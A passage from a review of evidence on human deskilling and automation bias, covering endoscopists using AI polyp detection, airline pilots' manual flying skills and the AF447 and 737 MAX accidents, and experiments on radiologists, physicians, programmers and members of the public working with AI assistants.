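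Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. An effect that lasts only as long as doctors keep using the tool would show up in Poland and fade in Norway. This does not explain why the Japanese doctors, who also alternated between AI and unaided examinations, showed no decline. Other differences between the Polish and Japanese studies include the tool, the patients and the length of the study, and no one has yet tested which of them matters.

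The experienced Norwegian doctors gained no measurable benefit from the tool. Zhou's hospital at Stanford also found no improvement in a three-month trial and dropped its tool, presumably while that was still easy to do. For such doctors, even a small loss of unaided skill would outweigh the benefit, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving priority to trainees and doctors early in their careers.

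Research outside colonoscopy has not settled whether clinicians lose unaided skill after AI is introduced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of AI and clinical reasoning, and the only direct evidence of lost unaided skill in the review is the Polish study. Sánchez selected the studies personally and did not aim to find every one, so others may exist. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the older detection software provide a partial comparison, but the researchers had no record of the radiologists' performance before they used it. Early results conflict on the separate question of whether trainees who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues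 (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later did better, but programmers in a trial described by Lenharo learned less when they used an AI assistant.

### Lost ability or reduced effort

If the Polish fall was real and the tool caused it, the doctors could have become less able to recognise a flat, pale adenoma even when looking straight at it. Or they could still recognise one but search less carefully, because on other days the tool helps them search. Both count as deskilling, but lost ability calls for practice or retraining, while less careful searching may only call for a reminder or regular feedback.

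The timing suggests that doctors' effort declined rather than their skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, which describes effort more than ability. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, but it doesn't show that this habit persists when the AI is off. The Norwegian results are also consistent with reduced effort, since doctors could resume careful searching soon after AI is removed.

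Van de Sande and colleagues suggest a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. There is no evidence yet that the Polish doctors got better at anything else. Such a shift could be sensible while the tool is on, but dangerous if doctors fail to switch back when it is off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the tool off.

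The detection rate alone cannot separate these explanations, because both would lower it. Other measurements could:

| Measurement with the tool off | Result if ability has faded | Result if doctors search less carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Finding adenomas in recorded videos, when told to do their best | Worse than before AI | About the same as before AI |
| Time and eye movement during ordinary examinations | May not change | Both fall |
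| Detection when doctors know a colleague will re-examine the patient | Stays low | Recovers at once |
| Detection in the weeks after the clinic removes the tool | Recovers slowly, with practice | Recovers quickly |

The video test is the most direct, provided that researchers also give it before doctors start using the tool. It leaves out camera handling, so a doctor could pass it and still be worse at exposing the bowel wall. Reduced effort and lost skill can also overlap. Someone who searches carelessly for several years may lose the ability to search well, so a three-month study might find only reduced effort where a longer one would find both.

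Researchers would also need to randomise doctors or clinics to receive the tool now or later, and measure both groups over the same months, to show that the tool was the cause. Season and national policy would then affect both groups alike. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the tool. A design with an early and a late group would need about 1,700 unaided examinations from each group in each period, or nearly 7,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points from 28.4%. This estimate doesn't allow for the tendency of results from the same doctor to be similar. A study of this size should be feasible, since the Norwegian team managed 5,013 examinations with 13 doctors.

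## Simulator studies and accident investigations of pilots

Airline pilots have depended on automation for far longer than endoscopists have, and airlines regularly test them in simulators. Most cockpit automation is conventional software. An autopilot follows control rules written by engineers, not learned from data, so pilots' experience is a poor guide to the unpredictable errors of a machine-learning model. Pilots' position as users is more comparable to that of people who use AI tools, because cockpit automation rarely fails, pilots rely on it for years, and they may have only seconds to take over when it does fail.

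An autopilot also sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but a sepsis model gives no sign when it misses a patient. Evidence from pilots therefore applies best to failures that the user knows about.

### Hand control and keeping track of the flight

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a NASA simulator. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from basic instruments, but only two still practised this even occasionally with both the autopilot and the flight director off. A flight director displays the control movements needed to stay on course, so a pilot who follows one steers by hand without working out where to steer.

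The pilots' manual flying was rusty but mostly sound. They made few serious errors on the approach, though they controlled speed less well when they had to abandon a landing and climb away.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had been practising. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

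Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
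| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but noticing did not reliably keep the aircraft out of danger. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, which is correct, but only five added thrust.

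These results suggest that knowledge is more fragile than control skills, whereas Bainbridge expected both to decay. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues used as their starting point, had found the same pattern. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their hand control well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated.

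The 747 study is weaker evidence of decline because it tested each pilot only once. Nobody had measured how well these 16 pilots navigated by beacon when they were younger, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still did it every week. The airport was unfamiliar to most of them and the copilot had instructions not to offer advice, so some of the errors may reflect a difficult task rather than a lost skill.

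Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots can preserve these skills by actively following what the computer does. But the correlation might also arise because easily distracted people navigate badly, with or without years of automation. The study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

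### Recent practice and accuracy

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, asked whether manual flying skill depends on recent practice or on a whole career of flying. The 66 pilots flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fare airline. In a simulator, each pilot flew an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway.

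The pilots had flown between zero and ten manual approaches in the previous month, averaging three. Those who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed on the approach. The correlation was −0.436 after adjusting for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the variation between pilots (0.436²). Total hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots with more hours on older, less automated aircraft made smoother control movements in parts of the exercise, but they did not keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed.

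Ebbatson compared experience with about 74 measures of performance, so chance alone would produce around four significant results. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 measures, and career hours on older aircraft to six. The measures overlap, so these counts are only a rough guide, but the link with recent practice looks real.

Practice may not have caused the better flying. Pilots at this airline could often choose whether to disconnect the autopilot, and skilled pilots may have done so more often. All of the pilots had also just completed their annual licence check, which included manual flying. This probably narrowed the differences between them, so the study may underestimate how much skill varies on an ordinary day.

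Long-haul pilots make few landings however keen they are to practise, so comparing them with short-haul pilots depends less on individual choice. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 pilots whom one European airline had selected at random and who hand-flew an approach without autopilot or flight director. Short-haul pilots had made 16 or 17 landings in the previous month, compared with two to four for long-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than rank, total hours or years since flight school.

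Age could easily have confounded this comparison, since airlines tend to give long-haul flights to senior pilots, but the older pilots did not always have less practice. The sample included both captains and first officers from each fleet. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), which analysed the same 126 pilots, gives an average age of 36 for the long-haul first officers and 43 for the short-haul captains. Aircraft type is harder to separate from practice, because every long-haul pilot flew an Airbus A340 and every short-haul pilot flew the much lighter A320. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but part of the difference could still come from the aircraft.

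*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared only the two most different groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. It appears to be part of the same project, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the 30 first officers. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 14. The difference in average accuracy was much clearer, with the captains' typical deviation more than twice that of the first officers.

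Pilots' own opinions are an uncertain guide to how automation affects their skills. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. But *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots performed below licence standard on basic instrument manoeuvres and had overrated their own skill.

Recent evidence from real flights is limited. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports an analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe, in which 25% to 30% of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The finding shows poor technique, though the landings were not necessarily bad. Without earlier data from the same pilots, it does not show that automation was the cause.

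### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, described how it happened in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, and their readings no longer matched. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against a stall. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots had to take over, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled.

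AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that, according to the chief investigator, the copilots never understood that they were in a stall. The warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

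Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. In the thin air at that height, the same control movement has a larger effect than near the ground. The BEA attributed the excessive control movements to startle and emotional shock, which the lack of training had "amplified", according to FlightGlobal.

Before the crash, the copilots had probably had almost no chance on ordinary flights to learn to fly by hand at high altitude. Airlines normally keep the autopilot on at cruising height, where aircraft fly with little vertical space between them. Popular accounts often present the crash as a case of skills lost to automation, but never-skilling better describes the copilots' lack of practice at high altitude. More hand-flown landings would have helped them only if what they learned carried over to thinner air.

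Equipment and training both changed after the accident. European regulators ordered airlines to replace probes of the type involved, and the BEA made 25 new recommendations in its final report, including better cockpit design and training.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

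On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the aircraft crashed and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157.

Boeing had considered this kind of fault manageable because pilots already had a checklist for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Its safety assessment assumed they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later revealed that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the other alarms a failed sensor would trigger. The Lion Air crew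 had to work out what was wrong while the control column shook and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the shaking control column or the checklist they had used, so neither the engineers nor the next crew learned how serious the fault was. The crew had worked around the fault without removing its cause, as call screeners in Allegheny County did with wrong risk scores.

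After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told pilots how to counter the fault. Boeing also began revising the software, but airlines kept flying the original version. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The second crash came before the revision was ready, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after these changes:

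| Part | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one sensor at a time | MCAS compares two and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much |
| Repetition | MCAS could activate repeatedly on a false reading | It activates once each time the measured angle becomes too steep |
| Strength | Repeated activations could overpower the pilot | The pilot can always counter it by pulling back on the control column |
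| Flight computers | One computer could send a wrong command unchecked | Two computers check each other's stabiliser commands |
| Sensor warning | The warning that sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft | It works on all of them |
| Pilot training | Existing 737 pilots needed no simulator session | Pilots must practise in a simulator, using revised checklists |

The crashes are not good evidence of deskilling, because few of the pilots could have practised this failure beforehand. Boeing had assumed that pilots would compensate for a fault in the tool, but had not tested whether they could under realistic conditions. A hospital makes a similar assumption if it justifies using an unreliable model by saying a doctor will check every result.

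### What an accident investigation can show

Investigators can reconstruct a single accident in great detail. Flight recorders preserve control movements, alarms and conversation, so investigators could establish that the autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected before a copilot pulled the nose up. They can also identify changes that would probably have prevented an accident. Different probes, a clearer warning or better training might each have been enough on Air France 447, but investigators cannot assign each factor a percentage of the blame.

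It is hard to tell from a crash how often pilots meet the same problem and cope. Before the Air France crash in 2009, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. Without a count of those flights, nobody can say whether the Air France copilots were unusually unprepared or unlucky.

Crash investigations also leave out the accidents that automation prevents. Suppose automation prevents 20 crashes and causes two by weakening pilots' skills. Investigators would examine only the two that happened, and someone who read only their reports could wrongly conclude that automation made flying more dangerous.

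### Rules on practice without automation

Regulators require pilots to demonstrate manual skills in simulators but mostly let airlines decide how much pilots fly by hand with passengers on board.

Under the standard US rules, airline captains must pass a proficiency check every year and complete another check or simulator training about six months later. Other pilots have longer intervals. Since March 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand during arrivals, departures and slow flight, control the aircraft without reliable airspeed readings, and recover from a full stall. Pilots must also make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but they can use the autopilot for most of each flight.

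European rules require pilots to take an airline check every six months and a licence check every year. The licence check includes a hand-flown approach with one engine simulated as failed. Airlines with an approved "evidence-based training" programme can replace these checks with regular simulator assessments of a wider set of skills. Recurrent training must also cover recovery from a stall or an extreme pitch or bank angle.

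EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It advises them to consider the weather, traffic, workload and crew's experience. The bulletin is not mandatory, and EASA decided the problem did not warrant a binding safety directive. The bulletin is more cautious than the FAA's 2022 advice, which suggests extensive manual flying on normal flights.

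Airlines' policies on cockpit automation differ widely. EASA describes some that require full automation except for take-off and landing, and others that encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

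Mandatory reporting covers more serious events. EU law requires pilots and airlines to report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours. US operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including flight-control failures. A clumsy manual approach that ends in a normal landing might not have to be reported under either system.

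Flight data monitoring can find some of those approaches. Airlines use software to scan flight recordings for unusual speeds, heights or control movements, and EASA recommends using the results to adjust policies on manual flying. But monitoring can discourage practice. Halldale describes a 2025 survey of just over 20 airlines that included comments that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear showing up in the data. Allegheny's call screeners reacted similarly when they believed managers were watching their override rates. If pilots avoid practising because they fear triggering an alert, the airline's figures may improve while its pilots get worse at flying by hand.

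### Whether required practice works

The evidence that recent practice helps is reasonably consistent, but it comes mainly from comparing pilots who already practised different amounts. It does not show how much manual flying a regulator should require, or whether an hour in a simulator can replace several landings on real flights. Long-haul pilots in the German-led studies also had regular simulator sessions, but still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues.

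What pilots practise probably matters as well. In the 747 study, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. Only seven of the 16 pilots reported any such practice, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

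Newer training methods have not settled the question. In July 2025, the United States and the international pilots' federation submitted a paper, *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence*, to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. They objected that nobody had compared the agency's competency-based training with conventional training. The federation has an interest in how airlines train its members, but the objection is still fair. Also in 2025, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* proposed a programme of regular manual exercises based partly on mathematical models of how skills fade. An airline would still have to try the programme to find out whether it works.

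An airline could randomly assign half of a group of long-haul pilots to extra manual practice for six months, then test everyone in a simulator without automation. The trial would need only about 64 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested about that many pilots in total across both groups. The test should include an unfamiliar instrument failure, since a pilot can fly a precise approach by hand and still lose track of what the aircraft is doing.

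### Skill losses beside the gains in safety

Flying has become much safer as airlines have automated it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, terrain warnings, air traffic control and training also contributed. EASA says automation has "contributed substantially" to safety by making routine procedures more precise and reducing opportunities for error, but does not estimate how much of the improvement is due to automation.

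These numbers put an upper limit on the harm from lost skill. Even if lost skill had caused every passenger death from 2018 to 2022, flying would still have been about 39 times safer than in the earlier period. Removing automation to preserve manual skill would therefore do more harm than good if automation accounts for even a modest part of the gain.

Airlines can keep the automation and still have pilots practise without it. Manual practice on passenger flights carries some risk because it takes up attention that the crew might need in busy airspace or bad weather. Simulators avoid that risk and let pilots rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to create in flight, but they cannot fully reproduce the surprise of a real failure.

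## Controlled experiments on whether users notice a tool's errors

Experimenters can choose when a tool fails, which an airline or a hospital cannot do. They can plant a known error, count how many people catch it, and compare the results with those of people who had better advice or no tool.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked for malfunctions. The monitor missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

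After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose monitor varied in reliability. High reliability alone does not explain the difference, because some of the constant monitors were consistently unreliable. When participants had no other task, they detected failures very well, however reliable the monitor was. They could evidently see the failures, but stopped looking once they also had to steer an aircraft. Their good performance without a second task doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point about watching quiet displays, because she expected attention to fail after about half an hour, which is when each session ended.

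### Why people stop checking a reliable tool

Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of 200 and checking a case takes 30 seconds. Someone who checks every case spends 100 minutes for each error they find. The other 199 checks only confirm that the tool was right, and they delay other work. Skipping a check seldom has a visible consequence, and even when it lets an error through, the user may not find out for years, as with a missed cancer. Users have regular reasons to check a tool that is noticeably worse at some times than others.

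Checking less can be sensible if errors are rare enough and do little harm. But users have to estimate how rare errors are from the ones they notice, and they notice very few once they stop checking.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

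| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate score on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the ratio of 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, about the same as the very experienced radiologists and better than the others. Even a rating one category away from the correct one counted as wrong.

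The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. How they would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided is unknown. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the answers, and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The high error rate could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences could have made them less careful.

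In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced doctors called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced doctors and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

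*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), which gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases, also found that experience helped. The more advanced trainees had about 91% lower odds of automation bias, though with so few trainees the true effect could be much smaller. Very experienced readers resisted false marks in the aneurysm study but often followed wrong ratings in the mammogram study, so experience reduces the risk but doesn't reliably remove it. Trainees who always have a tool may never acquire the protection that today's senior radiologists have.

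### Cancers that the tool did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when a tool misses a cancer, which leaves the user no suggestion to disagree with. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool, while a camera tracked their eyes.

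The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of them (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

The readers coped better with the tool's false marks, so they were not simply following it. Among 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, although it had placed three marks on the image. Those marks had suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

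Part of the result could be due to readers becoming less willing, for whatever reason, to recall women in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and also cleared more healthy women, and both happened. All of them did the round without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. Still, seeing the same images again would be more likely to help readers than to make them miss nearly half of the cancers they had caught before.

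Readers' eye movements changed less than their sensitivity. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. The radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". It did slightly, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at a cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

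Looking at less of an image does not necessarily harm performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists examined 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI they looked at less of the breast, yet their AUC rose. A tool that usually marks the right place lets people spend their time there, but this habit also makes them miss cancers that the tool leaves unmarked.

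Taib and colleagues deliberately included many of the tool's mistakes in their test, so their figures are weak evidence of its overall effect on patients. For evidence of that effect, Sánchez cites a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Radiologists can therefore be poor at noticing a tool's misses and still find more cancers with it than without it. Noticing its misses would matter more if the tool became less accurate.

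### Training and explanations

Hospitals often respond to automation bias by teaching staff about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

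Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those who received flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis top in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%. These averages seem to cover all six cases, so the difference in the three cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

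The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not that training is useless. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Doctors can also trust a tool too little. In another trial Sánchez describes, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' median score on difficult cases (76% with it and 74% without), although the model scored 92% by itself. Training that only made doctors more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

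Explanations of an AI model's predictions could in principle help doctors tell good advice from bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased model. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw these explanations, which were image-based.

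| AI predictions | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but they did not come close to full protection. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A picture may show where a model found its evidence but not whether that evidence is sound.

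The biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. If a tool gave biased predictions for some patients and standard ones for the rest, clinicians would do worse with it on average only if more than about 20% of patients got biased predictions (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). Even below that share, clinicians would still do worse on average for a group of patients for whom the tool was always biased.

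*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes another experiment in which explanations added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

### Programmers learning with an AI assistant

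Catching a tool's errors also takes skill, and using the tool may affect whether people acquire that skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

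The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI 67%, according to Lenharo. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 between those averages. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so this finding is more tentative than the main result. If it holds up, it matters for safety, because programmers need the same skill to find faults in AI-written code.

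People in the AI group used the assistant in different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted by watching recordings of their screens.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
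| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach. People who ask about concepts may already be more motivated or better at learning, so the table cannot show that copying their approach would produce the same score.

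According to Anthropic, participants also knew that a quiz would follow. Programmers at work usually have no quiz to prepare for, so they may pay even less attention to how the code works.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. An employer testing how well staff work without AI would need similar precautions.

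### Giving up after AI help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments on members of the public. They recruited 1,222 people and analysed the results of 1,058. Some participants answered a series of questions with a GPT-5 assistant, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three questions, while others had no assistant throughout. Participants could skip any question, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay, so skipping was a rough measure of willingness to keep trying.

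| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could help weak participants meet that threshold. They removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only six of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to six points, about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people, and the difference in skipping could easily have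 been due to chance. So the evidence that AI help lowers performance soon afterwards is stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%. The people who had not used the assistant did much better than the group that never had one (77%), although both had worked without help. The people who made each choice must therefore have differed in ability or motivation, even though a short test of easy fractions had found no significant differences between them. Such differences could also explain why those who asked for answers scored lowest.

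Missed practice or reduced effort could explain the AI group's lower scores without anyone having lost an ability. People without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many in the AI group had watched the assistant solve them. Reduced effort could also explain the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists.

### From one session to months of use

These experiments can show that a tool caused a change in behaviour, because researchers randomly chose who received it or what advice it gave, or compared the same people with and without it. But adaptation to a tool at work takes months, and most of the experiments lasted less than two hours.

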